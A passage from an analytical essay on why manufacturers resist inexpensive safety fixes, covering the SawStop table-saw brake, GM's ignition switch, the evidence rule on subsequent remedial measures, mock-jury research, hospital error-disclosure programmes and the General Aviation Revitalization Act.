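A company may also doubt that a fix will work outside the laboratory. Users may remove a device, or trust it and grow careless. If it makes the product expensive, they may use something more dangerous instead. The Power Tool Institute makes all three arguments about the saw brake. Using SawStop's own data, it calculates that people touch the blade nearly five times as often on a SawStop saw as on an ordinary one. It thinks they feel safe and leave off the blade guard, which exposes them to flying splinters and to wood that the blade throws back. It also expects that people who can't afford a table saw will use a hand-held circular saw turned upside down.

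The fivefold figure is probably too high. When someone touches a SawStop blade, the owner has to buy a new cartridge, so the company has a good chance of hearing about it. A toolmaker hears about a cut on an ordinary saw only if somebody reports it. More contacts might also be acceptable if they are much milder, and SawStop told the commission that more than 7,000 activations had caused no severe injuries.

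Users can switch the brake off with a bypass mode, which they need for cutting aluminium and very wet wood because these materials conduct electricity. The brake turns back on each time the user restarts the saw, so keeping it off permanently is a nuisance.

Doubters can point to the blade guard, an older and much cheaper device. Users had long complained that guards blocked their view or got in the way of certain cuts. Toolmakers responded with a modular guard that is easier to take off and put back, and from January 2010 the industry's voluntary standard required one on new table saws. Emergency departments treated about 30,100 blade injuries in 2010 and about 30,000 in 2021. The CPSC found no statistically significant trend over that period, even after adjusting for the number of saws in use.

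The commission found that the guard was not in use in 88.9% of the 2017 injuries it studied. The new guards seemed to do no better than the older type, since they were off in 22 of 25 cases, compared with 91 of 102. These figures alone are weak evidence about whether guards work, because if guards prevented every injury, every injured person would have been working without one. The flat trend is stronger evidence against the new guards, because it suggests that they did little for users as a group.

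The same study found that the risk of injury was about seven times higher on saws without the new guard, a result the toolmakers like to quote. The commission replied that the data covered a single year, that the type of guard was unknown in a fifth of the cases, and that careful people may be the ones who buy newer saws. A reduction anywhere near that size should also have shown up in the national figures as the new saws replaced the old, and it didn't.

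Toolmakers can fairly cite the guard as proof that a sensible device may achieve very little in the workshop. But the example is awkward for them, because they had been offering the guard as the alternative to the brake.

### The General Motors ignition switch

The best-known case of inattention began in 2002, when Ray DeGiorgio, an engineer at General Motors (GM), approved an ignition switch that turned more easily than the company's specification allowed. GM put it in the Saturn Ion, the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars. A heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could turn the switch while the car was moving, shutting off the engine and power steering and disabling the airbags. GM recalled about 2.6 million cars over the switch in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

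GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why this had taken more than a decade. His *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company Regarding Ignition Switch Recalls* (2014) attributes much of the delay to how GM's engineers classified the problem. They knew by 2005 that the cars could stall, but they considered this a matter of customer convenience because a driver could still steer and brake. They hadn't realised that the airbags would not inflate once the switch had moved.

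The label determined how they judged a fix, because a safety problem has to be corrected, whereas fixing an inconvenience has to be worth the expense. According to company emails that congressional investigators released, a better switch would have added about 90 cents to the cost of each car and saved 10 to 15 cents in warranty repairs. (At a 2014 hearing, Representative Diana DeGette gave the added cost as 57 cents.) GM rejected the change. At 90 cents each, better switches for all the recalled cars would have cost about $2.3 million, or less than $20,000 for each death, but nobody at GM made that calculation because nobody had connected the switch with deaths.

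In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch after all, without changing the part number. GM staff who later investigated crashes saw that the airbags failed in older Cobalts and not in newer ones, but their records listed the same switch for both. An engineer working for the family of Brooke Melton, who died in a Cobalt in 2010, found the difference in 2013 by comparing old and new switches. DeGiorgio said he didn't remember approving the change.

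Valukas blamed GM's organisation more than any plot. Committee after committee discussed the switch without anyone taking responsibility for it. Employees described the "GM nod", in which everyone in a meeting agrees to a plan that nobody then carries out. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, told staff that Valukas had found no cover-up by the company and no employee who had traded off safety against cost.

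The other reading starts from a 2008 GM training presentation, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration published in 2014. It listed 69 words and phrases that employees should avoid when they wrote about the company's cars. Some were absurd, such as "Kevorkianesque" and "rolling sarcophagus", but the list also included "defect", "safety" and "problem". Employees were supposed to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect", and "issue" instead of "problem". People who choose their words this way are thinking about who might read the document in court.

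The presentation came three years after GM rejected the better switch, so it can't have caused that decision, but the habit existed before the presentation. GM's 2005 bulletin to dealers about the switch left out the word "stall" because staff thought it might suggest that the cars needed a recall. Valukas also found that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any, although none of them could name a lawyer who had said so.

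Inattention is the better explanation for the decisions of 2005 and 2006. If GM's managers had understood the danger and feared the lawsuits, they would hardly have haggled over 90 cents. But fear of liability probably made the inattention worse. An engineer who isn't allowed to write "safety problem" writes "issue" instead, and the next person to open the file sees no reason to hurry.

Inattention doesn't explain GM's later conduct. In a 2015 agreement with federal prosecutors, the company admitted that it had concealed the defect from the regulator from 2012 until early 2014, and it paid $900 million. Valukas's conclusion also calls for caution, because his law firm had worked for GM before, and because GM, which faced claims for punitive damages, was better off being found incompetent than ruthless. On the other hand, GM couldn't keep track of its own part numbers, so it would have struggled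 to run a conspiracy.

The unchanged part number is consistent with both concealment and carelessness, since an engineer hiding his mistake would have kept the old number and a careless one might have too. Chrysler's quiet change to its latch post in 1988 is ambiguous in the same way.

### What the sceptics still have to explain

Some internal documents explicitly cite liability. British American Tobacco's 1983 document on self-extinguishing cigarettes is harder for sceptics to discount than the toolmakers' memos and minutes, because it gives liability as the reason for a decision. The memos and minutes may show only that some employees worried about lawsuits, as some do in any large company, whatever its managers decide.

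Henry Cook's advice about the minivan latch also counts against this view, even though it doesn't mention lawsuits. He had priced the part and thought the matter through, so neither cost nor inattention explains his objection.

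## Whether making a fix really increases liability

A firm that refuses a cheap fix because it fears lawsuits must believe that jurors will hear about the fix and that this will cost the firm money. Neither is certain. American law keeps jurors from hearing about many fixes. In one experiment, mock jurors who heard about a fix sided with the injured person more often, but in one of the two cases they awarded him less.

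### What the evidence rule excludes

In 1883 Minnesota's highest court refused to treat a railway's repairs to a switch as proof of negligence. The court reasoned that more careful people are more likely to add a safeguard after an accident, so treating the safeguard as an admission of fault would be "an inducement for continued negligence" (quoted in Boyko and Vacca, *Who Knew?*, 2007).

The same principle became Federal Rule of Evidence 407 in 1975. The rule governs federal trials, and most states have something similar. Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence* gives the current text, which a judge applies roughly like this:

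1. The judge asks whether the measure would have made the earlier injury less likely. New safety devices, warnings and designs count, and so do changes in company rules and even the dismissal of an employee, according to *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined*.
2. The judge checks that the measure came after the plaintiff's injury.
3. If it did, the plaintiff's lawyer can't use it to prove negligence or other culpable conduct, a defect in the product or its design, or the need for a warning.
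4. The lawyer may still use it for another purpose. The rule mentions impeachment, which means discrediting a witness. It also mentions ownership, control and the feasibility of precautions, but only if the defendant disputes them.
5. Even then, the judge may exclude the evidence as unfairly prejudicial, or tell the jurors to consider it only for the permitted purpose.

Suppose a metal press crushes a worker's hand and the company then adds a guard. The worker's lawyer can't use the new guard to prove that the old press was defective. But if the company claims that no guard would have fitted, or that a subsidiary made all the decisions about guards, the lawyer can use the new guard to rebut that claim. The lawyer can also use it to contradict an engineer who testifies that the old press was as safe as anyone could make it.

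The company can avoid the feasibility exception by conceding that a guard was possible. But the worker usually has to prove this, so by conceding it the company gives up part of its defense. Mueller and Kirkpatrick, in the treatise that Givelber quotes, say that juries often hear about later fixes unless the defendant all but concedes the points the fixes bear on. They call this "cold comfort".

In Massachusetts, a later fix can also help show that a manufacturer knew of a defect, as in a 1999 case against Chrysler cited in the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Guide to Evidence Section 407. Subsequent remedial measures* (2026). In Texas, a manufacturer's letter to a buyer about a defect is admissible to prove the defect (*Rule 407 Texas Rules of Evidence*). A Texas manufacturer therefore has some protection when it improves its new units, but loses much of it if it writes to the owners of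 old ones about the defect.

### The 1997 amendment and California's objection

The original federal rule mentioned only negligence and culpable conduct, so it didn't address strict liability, which doesn't depend on carelessness. McQuillan explains in *Limiting Limited Liability* that most federal appeals courts applied the rule to strict liability claims anyway, but the Eighth and Tenth Circuits did not. A 1997 amendment settled the matter for federal courts by barring the use of later fixes to prove a product defect.

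California had already reached the opposite conclusion. Its statute also referred only to "negligence or culpable conduct", and in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state's Supreme Court held that it did not cover strict liability. *§ 13.07 Strict Liability Cases* summarises the court's reasoning that a large corporation will improve its product whatever the evidence rule is, because it worries about its public image and future lawsuits. If the court was right, excluding evidence of the fix deprives the jury of useful information without making anyone safer.

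Other states were divided over *Ault*. Minnesota's courts rejected it, while the rules in Connecticut, Hawaii and Iowa expressly exempt strict liability cases from the ban on evidence of later fixes. Maine once let jurors hear such evidence even in negligence cases. Harvard Wiki's *Locking the Barn Door* reproduces the note to Maine's rule, which called the fear of discouraging repairs "unpersuasive today".

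This variety weakens the protection for a manufacturer that sells nationwide, because it has to decide on a design before it knows where the next injured customer will sue. A cautious company lawyer will advise it to assume that some jury will hear about the change.

### Fixes the rule does not cover

The rule protects only fixes made after the plaintiff's injury, and this gap matters more for the liability motive than any of the rule's exceptions. The committee that drafted the 1997 amendment explained in its note, reproduced in Justia's *Rule 407*, that a change the defendant made before the accident falls outside the rule, even if the company made it after designing and building the product.

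Suppose a firm sells a saw in 2020 and improves the design in 2022. The rule bars an owner injured by the old saw in 2021 from using the improvement to prove a defect, but it does not apply if the injury happens in 2023. So a firm with many units already in use gets protection for injuries that happened before the improvement, but none for those its old units cause later.

Boyko and Vacca think that this matters little, because jurors will probably see an improvement made before the accident as a sign of care. That is plausible for a landlord who replaced the stairs before someone fell on them, but less plausible for a manufacturer, because the person suing was hurt by a unit without the improvement. A judge may still exclude evidence of the improvement as irrelevant or prejudicial, but the firm can't count on that.

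The rule offers even less protection when someone other than the defendant makes the fix. Most courts that have considered the question let jurors hear about it. They reason that a company that isn't on trial isn't admitting fault by making a fix and doesn't need the rule to encourage it. The saw makers' fear was therefore partly justified, because once a rival sells a safer design, Rule 407 usually won't keep it from the jury. The companies that reportedly threatened Liggett over its safer cigarette would have faced the same problem.

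| What happened | Does the federal rule keep it out as proof of fault? |
|---|---|
| The defendant changed the design after the injury | Yes |
| The defendant changed the design before the injury | No |
| The defendant decided on a change before the injury and made it afterwards | The change, yes; the decision, no |
| The defendant investigated the accident | No, in a slim majority of courts |
| Another firm changed its own product | No, in most courts |
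| A government ordered the defendant to make the change | Some courts say no |

The distinction between a decision and a change comes from a 1987 case in which a hose broke loose and sprayed a truck driver with sulphuric acid. The company had already decided to replace the couplings on its hoses, but didn't replace them until after the accident. The appeals court excluded evidence of the replacement but said the jury could hear about the decision. Rule 407 protects what a company does after an injury, but largely doesn't cover what its staff wrote beforehand. François Castaing's hypothetical engineer, whose memo proposing a better brake becomes evidence against her employer, therefore has good reason to worry.

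Some courts hold that the rule does not cover fixes ordered by the government, because only voluntary fixes need encouragement. A firm that expects a regulator to require a change therefore has a reason to make it before the order comes, while the rule still applies.

Courts also disagree about whether the fix must be related to the plaintiff's injury. Denise Chlopek lost most of a toe after using a cooling device continuously following foot surgery, and the manufacturer later changed the label to warn against continuous use. In 2007 the appeals court excluded the new label as evidence and said the company's motive for changing it was irrelevant. But in 2021 a federal judge in Ohio, hearing a case about a hernia implant, required some causal connection between the injury and the later measure. He thought the rule would otherwise have no logical limit. McQuillan agrees with the Ohio judge.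 Under this approach, a company that improves its product for purely commercial reasons may get less protection than one that improves it because somebody was hurt.

### How mock jurors respond to a fix

All of this matters only if fixes influence jurors' decisions. In *How Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures Matters*, Chao (2019) reports testing this with his student Kylie Santos on more than 1,700 mock jurors. Each watched a narrated slide presentation of 15 to 17 minutes, in which a judge introduced a case, lawyers for each side argued it, and the judge explained the law. The jurors then decided whether the defendant was liable and, if so, set damages and decided how far the injured person was to blame.

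In the staircase case, a woman fell down a steep staircase in her apartment building and sued the landlord. Different groups saw different versions:

- the basic case;
- the same case, with the landlord arguing that a safer staircase was not feasible;
- the same again, with evidence that he later added a landing;
- the same again, with an instruction to use that evidence only for a limited purpose;
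- the same again, with the reasons for the instruction.

In the other case, a man hurt while snowboarding sued the manufacturer over the board's design. The manufacturer argued that the board was as safe as it could be while still letting customers choose their own bindings. Some jurors learned that the company had later produced a safer design, and some of them also heard an instruction, with or without the reasons for it.

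Learning about the fix made jurors more likely to find the defendant liable in both the staircase case and the snowboard case. The effect was larger for the staircase, but substantial and statistically significant in both. This is the best direct evidence that firms are right to fear that jurors will hold a fix against them.

The simple instruction in the snowboard case told jurors to use the redesign only to judge the company's claim that the original was the safest possible, and it had no apparent effect. The longer instruction added that the law is meant to encourage people to fix problems, and that companies can improve products that were never defective, but the reduction in findings of liability was not significant. In the staircase case, an instruction with reasons did significantly reduce findings of liability, though they remained more common than they would have been without the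 fix. A judge who wants jurors to disregard a fix should therefore probably tell them why, but a defendant can't rely on this working.

Surprisingly, average damages in the snowboard case fell from $310,000 to $259,000 when jurors knew about the redesign, according to Chao's *Rethinking Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures*, a summary for New York University's Civil Jury Project. Contributory negligence, the snowboarder's own share of the fault, rose from 31% to 46%. Neither change was statistically significant on its own. If knowing about the redesign had no effect, chance alone would produce a change at least as large 7.6% of the time for damages (p = .076) and 11% of the time for contributory negligence (p = .11). But net damages, the amount the snowboarder would receive after a deduction for his own fault, fell significantly (p = .04).

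If the two percentages are average shares of the blame, the snowboarder would have kept about $214,000 without evidence of the redesign and $140,000 with it. With the evidence, he would have to win about one and a half times as often to recover as much on average. If awards against the hypothetical firm with a million old units fell by the same proportion, its annual bill for those units would drop from $60 million to about $52 million, even if the plaintiffs' win rate rose from 30% to 40%.

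That calculation is too uncertain to guide a company's decisions. The staircase case showed no significant effect on damages. In the snowboard case, the average value of a claim, counting both wins and losses, did not differ significantly between versions. The two effects may have cancelled out, or there may have been a moderate gain or loss that the study was too small to detect. The 1,700 jurors were split among at least nine versions, so on average fewer than 200 people saw each one, and only those who found the defendant liable set damages.

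Chao suspects that the redesign made the manufacturer look like a good citizen and therefore less blameworthy. Another possibility is that the jurors who found against the manufacturer only because they saw evidence of the fix had doubts about the snowboarder's case, and so gave him less money and more of the blame. The average award could then fall even if nobody thought better of the company.

The design of the experiment may also exaggerate how much a fix helps plaintiffs win. In both cases the defendant had said that a safer design was infeasible, or nearly so, and the fix was evidence against that claim. As JD Supra observes, a fix can undermine the credibility of a defendant who denies responsibility. It might do less harm to the case of a company that admitted it could have done better but said its original design was reasonable.

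The study also didn't compare a firm that made a fix with one that knew about the fix and refused it. Jurors in the basic version heard nothing about a fix. A real firm that refuses one may leave a record like Henry Cook's latch memo, which can look much worse to a jury than a redesigned latch.

The usual objections to mock juries apply as well. The participants were online volunteers earning a few dollars, and their verdicts had no real consequences. They heard lawyers' arguments instead of watching days of testimony. *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases* says that leaving out cross-examination can make such experiments a weaker guide to real trials. This kind of experiment also can't show whether a fix would lead more people to sue or to hold out for larger settlements.

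### Why refusing a fix can be more dangerous

Mueller and Kirkpatrick object that a mass producer usually risks more by leaving a known problem alone than by fixing it. Their objection applies even if jurors do hold fixes against firms, and it is close to what the California court assumed in *Ault*. Mueller and Kirkpatrick add that Rule 407 can do little to reassure a company that still fears lawsuits from past customers, because the issue of feasibility is so hard to avoid in product cases.

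Wisconsin's Supreme Court said more bluntly in 1983 that there was no empirical evidence that people even knew about the rule, let alone acted on it. That is fair about landlords with loose stairs, but less so about large manufacturers, whose lawyers certainly know the rule. The aircraft-parts engineers Sontag described were at least worried about how a change would look, whether or not they knew the rule by number.

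The objection depends on people suing over future injuries and having a reasonable chance of winning. Givelber accepts that the prospect of such suits will usually lead a company to correct a hazard. He thinks tobacco was different because smokers kept buying cigarettes after they knew the risks, so a company that changed nothing had little to fear from their claims.

He drew a mixed conclusion from the tobacco documents. Fear of lawsuits gave lawyers a large role in research and marketing, and it contributed to what he calls "a culture of obfuscation". He cites Helmut Wakeham, a senior Philip Morris researcher, who wrote that the industry's scientists had not been allowed to help with the health problem "because of the liability suit situation". He also quotes the scholar Wendy Wagner, who argues that the law rewards this kind of ignorance because injured people rarely do their own scientific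 research, so a company that does none can usually avoid liability.

Yet Givelber concludes that the lawyers' advice probably did not make cigarettes more dangerous, and may have done a little good. By the time lawyers took charge, it was reasonably clear that nobody could make tobacco smoke harmless. Smokers who switched to low-tar brands seem to have compensated by inhaling harder. So when lawyers stopped the companies from advertising some cigarettes as healthier, they were mostly stopping false claims. Givelber accepts that smokers might have benefited from switching to the cigarettes that did better in biological tests, but only if several very large assumptions hold.

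This verdict concerns an industry that may never have had a good fix available, so we can learn little from it about minivan latches, which Chrysler's engineers knew how to improve. Wakeham's complaint and Wagner's argument apply more widely, since a company can avoid learning about a hazard whether or not someone could have fixed it.

### What refusal cost the saw makers

Table-saw makers refused an available fix, and we can estimate what that cost them in court. Carlos Osorio, a floor installer, badly injured his hand on a Ryobi bench saw in 2005. He argued that the saw was defective because it lacked a device like Stephen Gass's brake. In 2010 a federal jury in Boston awarded him $1.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the verdict the next year. Rule 407 did not bar evidence about the brake, because it belonged to another company and was on sale before he was hurt.

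The verdict encouraged others to sue, and by 2013 people injured by table saws had filed about 150 suits. This seems to fit what Mueller and Kirkpatrick would predict for a company that leaves a known hazard alone. But the manufacturers also won cases. An Illinois jury found for Ryobi against Brandon Stollings, though an appeals court ordered a new trial in 2013, partly because Ryobi's lawyer had improperly suggested that the suit was part of a joint venture with Gass to force the company to buy a licence.

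Even if all 150 suits had ended like Osorio's, the manufacturers would have paid $225 million plus their legal fees. The Consumer Product Safety Commission later estimated that the brake would add at least $193 to the cost of making each bench saw. The industry sold about 400,000 bench saws a year, so the brake would have cost it about $77 million a year before royalties. Losing all the suits would therefore have cost about as much as installing the brake for three years.

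That makes refusal look like a reasonable bet for a company interested only in profit. Emergency departments were treating about 30,000 blade injuries a year, and 150 suits is 0.5 per cent of one year's total. Most people who cut themselves on a saw never sue, perhaps because they blame themselves. Mueller and Kirkpatrick's argument depends on future injuries being expensive for the manufacturer, and most saw injuries were not.

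By contrast, refusing a 50-cent latch that could prevent $225 million in awards would make sense only if the manufacturer feared enormous extra liability on its old units.

### Hospitals that admit their errors

Hospitals provide some evidence on what happens when an organisation deliberately admits fault. In the early 2000s the University of Michigan's health system began to investigate injuries promptly, tell patients when it had made a mistake, and offer them compensation. Hospital lawyers had long feared that this would invite claims.

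Claims fell rather than rose after one health system began disclosing its medical errors. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) covers 1995 to 2007. The average monthly rate of new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters, and the rate of lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The typical time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95. The health system also spent less on compensation and lawyers.

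The programme may have caused only part of the improvement. Malpractice claims were falling across Michigan towards the end of the period, and the study had no comparison group of other hospitals. Michigan's health system also had its own insurance company and a closed medical staff, and often accepted legal responsibility itself. Elsewhere, a hospital, its doctors and several insurers may all have to agree before anyone can make an offer.

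A later study by Kachalia and other colleagues (2018), in the journal *Health Affairs*, dealt with part of this problem by comparing four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted such programmes with similar hospitals that didn't. New claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, and most other measures did not change significantly. Liability did not get worse at any of them, which goes against the lawyers' fear. This result is less impressive than Michigan's but more convincing.

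These hospital results do not apply directly to manufacturers. A carmaker that admits a latch is weak helps every owner of the same van with their claims, while a hospital that admits one surgeon's error gives its other patients little help with theirs. The hospitals also offered money with the admission, which may be why fewer patients sued. A manufacturer that quietly improves next year's model offers nothing to people already hurt.

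## How to tell which motive decided a case

Documents and testimony often fit several motives, so it helps to ask what a firm would do differently under each. If a change affects only one of the considerations a firm weighs, a firm motivated by that consideration should change its decision, and other firms should not. The predictions below are inferred from this reasoning, and nobody seems to have published a test of them as a set.

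### What each motive predicts

If a firm resists a fix because it fears liability, legal immunity for old units should remove most of its resistance. A mandate should reduce the resistance, because a firm that makes a required change admits less than one that volunteers, and its rivals have to make the same change. Newcomers should adopt the fix first because they have no old units that it could make look defective.

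A firm that fears setting a precedent would likely fight even a mild rule but offer the fix voluntarily to avoid the rule. A firm that wants control of design would likely accept a performance standard but refuse a design standard.

If a firm's motive is marketing, it should not object to a fix that buyers can't see. It should also accept a visible fix that the law requires of every seller, since buyers frightened by the fix couldn't switch to a rival without it.

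If the obstacle is direct cost, resistance should fall as the fix gets cheaper, and the fix should appear first on expensive models, where it adds the smallest percentage to the price. If the obstacle is inattention, there should be no organised resistance, because a firm won't pay lawyers to fight a fix it hasn't noticed.

Many of these predictions overlap. A quiet change to next year's model suits a firm that fears juries, but also one that fears alarming its customers. Newcomers might go first simply because they have customers to win. Suppose they go first in 90% of the cases where established firms fear liability, and in 70% of the cases where they don't. Someone who thought the liability motive as likely as not should then raise that estimate only to 56% on seeing a newcomer go first. It would be far more telling if a firm dropped its opposition soon after gaining immunity. If that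 happened in 60% of liability cases and 10% of others, the estimate would rise to 86%. (All four percentages are invented.)

The best way to tell the motives apart would be to make the firm an offer that satisfies some of them and not others. For example, the offer could combine a performance standard for a hidden part, binding on every seller, with immunity for units already sold. A firm worried about liability, control or marketing should accept. A firm that refuses is probably worried about precedent or cost, and offering to subsidize the part would show which.

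### The cases side by side

Real disputes rarely include such an offer, so most of the evidence is about what people said. In the table, "documented" means the firm or its trade group put the concern in writing, publicly or privately. "Alleged" means the concern comes from a witness, an opponent or a later analyst, or from a document with more than one plausible reading. "Absent" means the evidence discussed so far contains no real sign of the concern.

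| Case | Liability | Precedent | Control | Marketing | Cost, poor fix or inattention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrysler's minivan latch | Alleged | Alleged | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Liggett's XA cigarette | Alleged | Alleged | Absent | Alleged | Alleged |
| Fire-safe cigarettes | Documented | Alleged | Absent | Absent | Alleged |
| Table-saw brake | Documented | Absent | Documented | Alleged | Documented |
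| Smart guns in New Jersey | Absent | Alleged | Absent | Alleged | Alleged |
| Beretta and the Smith & Wesson agreement | Absent | Documented | Documented | Alleged | Documented |
| Seat belts at General Motors, 1955 | Alleged | Absent | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged |
| General Motors' ignition switch | Alleged | Absent | Absent | Absent | Documented |

Aosncern may be documented without having decided the case. The Chrysler row also understates the evidence, because Henry Cook's memo points to liability or precedent as the motive but doesn't show which.

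The two documented entries for liability come from papers that the companies never meant for the public, while those for precedent and control come from public statements. This difference probably reflects what firms are willing to admit more than what they fear.

### Why the stated reason is a poor guide

A firm with several reasons for refusing a fix will naturally give the most respectable one in public. If it said the fix would make its old products look defective, plaintiffs could quote that to a jury, and if it said it didn't want customers to think about injuries, it would sound callous. Cost, doubts about whether the fix works, and engineers' freedom to choose the best design are much easier to defend, and they are often partly true.

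Private records are a better guide but are often missing. Peterman (1994) writes in *General Aviation Engineering in a Product Liability Environment* that some aircraft companies strictly enforce a policy of destroying records that the law doesn't require and that have no demonstrated benefit to the company.

Whether a motive counts as respectable also depends on the audience. A firm that wants Congress to limit lawsuits has good reason to say that lawsuits are stopping it from improving its products, but it would be foolish to say so in front of a jury.

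A case may also have no single deciding motive, because a firm weighs the total of its expected costs. Suppose a fix would gain a firm $10 million. Its direct cost is $3 million, and the firm expects to lose $4 million through added liability, $2 million through later rules and $2 million through alarmed customers. The total is $11 million, so the firm refuses. Removing any one of the four costs would bring the total below $10 million and change the decision, so each was decisive.

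The motives also reinforce one another. A federal safety standard can set a precedent for later standards and give later plaintiffs evidence. People in the same company may have different motives. If lawyers, engineers and the sales department can each block a change, the company can refuse it without agreeing on a reason.

### Why the saw makers fought a mandate

Fear of liability alone doesn't explain why table-saw makers opposed a federal mandate for about two decades. A mandate would have applied to all of them at once, so none would have had to tell a jury why a rival's new saw was safer. After 2004, blocking a mandate also could no longer keep juries from learning about the safer design, because SawStop was selling it.

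The liability motive can explain some of the opposition, because a mandate would not have protected manufacturers from lawsuits over the millions of old saws still in use. People hurt by those saws could have argued that the government now considered a saw without a brake unreasonably dangerous.

But this probably wasn't the main reason, because losing every lawsuit filed by 2013 would have cost the makers only about as much as fitting the brake for three years.

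Cost, patents and precedent would each give a firm reason to oppose the rule. The industry's voluntary blade guard looks like a substitute that a firm worried about precedent would offer, but a firm facing an expensive rule would offer a cheaper alternative whether or not it had that worry. Bosch's attempt to sell its own injury-reducing saw in 2015 best fits a mixture of motives. SawStop had already made the old saws look bad by then, so Bosch had little to protect by not selling a safer one, but it still had good reason to oppose a rule that would strengthen a competitor's patents.

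A mandate combined with cheap compulsory licences would have separated these explanations. If the makers had accepted it, patents were the obstacle.

### A law that cut off old liability

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 changed liability for a whole industry and left most of the other motives alone. It applies to aircraft with 20 or fewer seats that don't fly scheduled airline services. People generally can't sue the manufacturer over a crash if the aircraft was delivered more than 18 years earlier. The exceptions include manufacturers that hid required safety information from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots' associations lobbied hard for the Act, even though their members were giving up the right to sue.

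The Act comes close to an ideal test of the liability motive. Manufacturers remained liable for new planes, so they still had their usual reason to make those safer, but they no longer had to worry about liability for most of the old ones. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) reports that about 65% of small aircraft were past the age limit as soon as the Act passed.

Such a law would reverse the decision of the hypothetical firm with a million old units. If 65% of the claims on those units disappeared, the extra liability from making the fix would fall from $20 million a year to $7 million. The firm would then gain $4.6 million from the fix in the first year instead of losing $8.4 million. So if firms had been holding back improvements for fear that they would be used as evidence that older planes were defective, some improvements should have appeared soon after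 1994.

Manufacturing did recover. GAO's *General Aviation* (2001), a review by Congress's audit office, reports that American manufacturers shipped about 18,000 small aircraft in 1978, only 928 in 1994, and 2,816 in 2000. One large manufacturer was defending around 900 lawsuits at its peak in the early 1980s and about 80 by 2001. In AIN's *Remembering GARA* (2024), Ed Bolen, then a Senate aide who worked on the bill, recalls that Cessna's chairman, Russ Meyer, came out of the signing ceremony and announced that the company would build piston-engine planes again.

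The Act probably explains much of the rise in aircraft shipments. Experts GAO consulted also pointed to the strong economy and to fractional ownership, in which several people or companies share an aircraft. But most shared aircraft were business jets, so sharing can't explain much of the nearly fourfold rise in shipments of piston planes.

The recovery is much weaker evidence that manufacturers had been afraid to make fixes. A company can stop building planes because lawsuits are expensive, even if it doesn't worry that an improvement would look like an admission of fault. Bolen says manufacturers usually won these suits but spent an average of $500,000 defending each one. Reducing that expense would make production more attractive even if no manufacturer had ever held back a safer design.

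**New safety features.** The most direct evidence comes from Unison Industries, which makes aircraft ignition systems. In 1986 Sontag, its president, told a Senate hearing about a product the company had held back, though he didn't name one in his 1994 paper. According to AOPA's *Educate your mags*, a column by a member of the pilots' association who was at the hearing, Sontag said Unison had developed a new ignition system and then shelved it because it feared that lawyers would treat any change to its existing magnetos, the devices that fire the spark plugs, as a sign that they were unsafe. He promised the senators that Unison wouldn't introduce the new products until Congress gave the industry some relief.

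Congress changed the liability law in 1994, and Unison launched an electronic ignition system in 1996. This is what we would expect if liability was the motive, and Sontag predicted it eight years before the law changed. He was lobbying for a bill at the time, so he had a reason to exaggerate. But if Unison was bluffing, it lost sales by keeping a useful product off the market for a decade.

The case has two weaknesses. First, the design Unison shelved would have replaced magnetos, while the 1996 product added a microprocessor to them and was far more capable, so better electronics may explain some of the delay. Second, the advantages AOPA lists are mostly easier starting, more power and lower fuel consumption. Unison's decision shows that fear of liability can stop an improvement, but it isn't a clear case of a firm resisting a safety fix.

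The industry-wide evidence is less specific. GAO's experts said that manufacturers had offered no important advances in safety or technology before the Act, although the average inflation-adjusted price of a new single-engine piston plane had more than doubled between 1975 and 1990. The manufacturers' trade group said that spending on research and development rose by more than 150% after the Act, but that figure doesn't show how much went to safety.

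The best-known new feature was the whole-aircraft parachute that Cirrus fitted to its SR20. Bolen thinks the Act probably encouraged the company's founders, who had been making kit planes, to sell a finished one. But Cirrus had hardly any aircraft old enough for the Act to cover, and the Act would not cover its new ones until they were 18 years old. The parachute therefore supports the prediction that newcomers act first more than the prediction that immunity frees established firms to act. NASA had also set up a research consortium in 1994 to develop new technology for small aircraft, including equipment to help people survive accidents.

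A fix can also create new liability, separate from any admission of an old mistake. Peterman describes a manufacturer that moved its landing-gear and flap controls to match an FAA recommendation, and then faced a claim that the new position had "confused the pilot". The Act gives no protection against such a claim until the part is 18 years old.

The General Aviation Revitalization Act (GARA) may discourage some fixes to old planes, because its 18-year limit on lawsuits starts again for a new part. According to AVweb's *GARA*, a federal appeals court has ruled that a flight manual counts as part of the aircraft, so revising one can restart the 18 years. A manufacturer that wants to add a hazard warning to a manual therefore has to consider whether doing so will expose it to lawsuits again.

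Critics of the Act had warned that manufacturers would become careless if people couldn't sue them. Helland and Tabarrok studied whether pilots become more careful when they lose the right to sue. An owner's legal position changes when a plane turns 18, even though the plane's basic design stays the same, so they compared planes on either side of the age limit, before and after the Act. They used a sample of 20,000 aircraft from the federal registry for 1982 to 2003 and controlled for age, model and year of manufacture.

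A plane's chance of having an accident in a given year fell by about 11%, from a baseline of 0.74%, once people could no longer sue its manufacturer. A second comparison, using only planes that reached 18 after the law passed, gave almost the same result. The effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, which makes it less likely that something else about 18-year-old planes was responsible. A narrower comparison of 17- and 19-year-old planes showed a fall of about 15%, but this could have been chance. Tabarrok writes in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) that the main estimate was 13.6% in the version published in 2012.

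Pilots seem to have changed how they flew. They made fewer night flights in the exempt planes and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

The estimate of lives saved is less convincing. Helland and Tabarrok calculate that an 11% fall would have meant about 150 fewer accidents and 58 fewer deaths in a year like 1993. But when they separated minor accidents from major ones, they found a decline only in the minor ones. Minor accidents made up 12% of the total, so nearly all of them would have had to disappear to produce the overall result, which the researchers thought was too large a change to believe.

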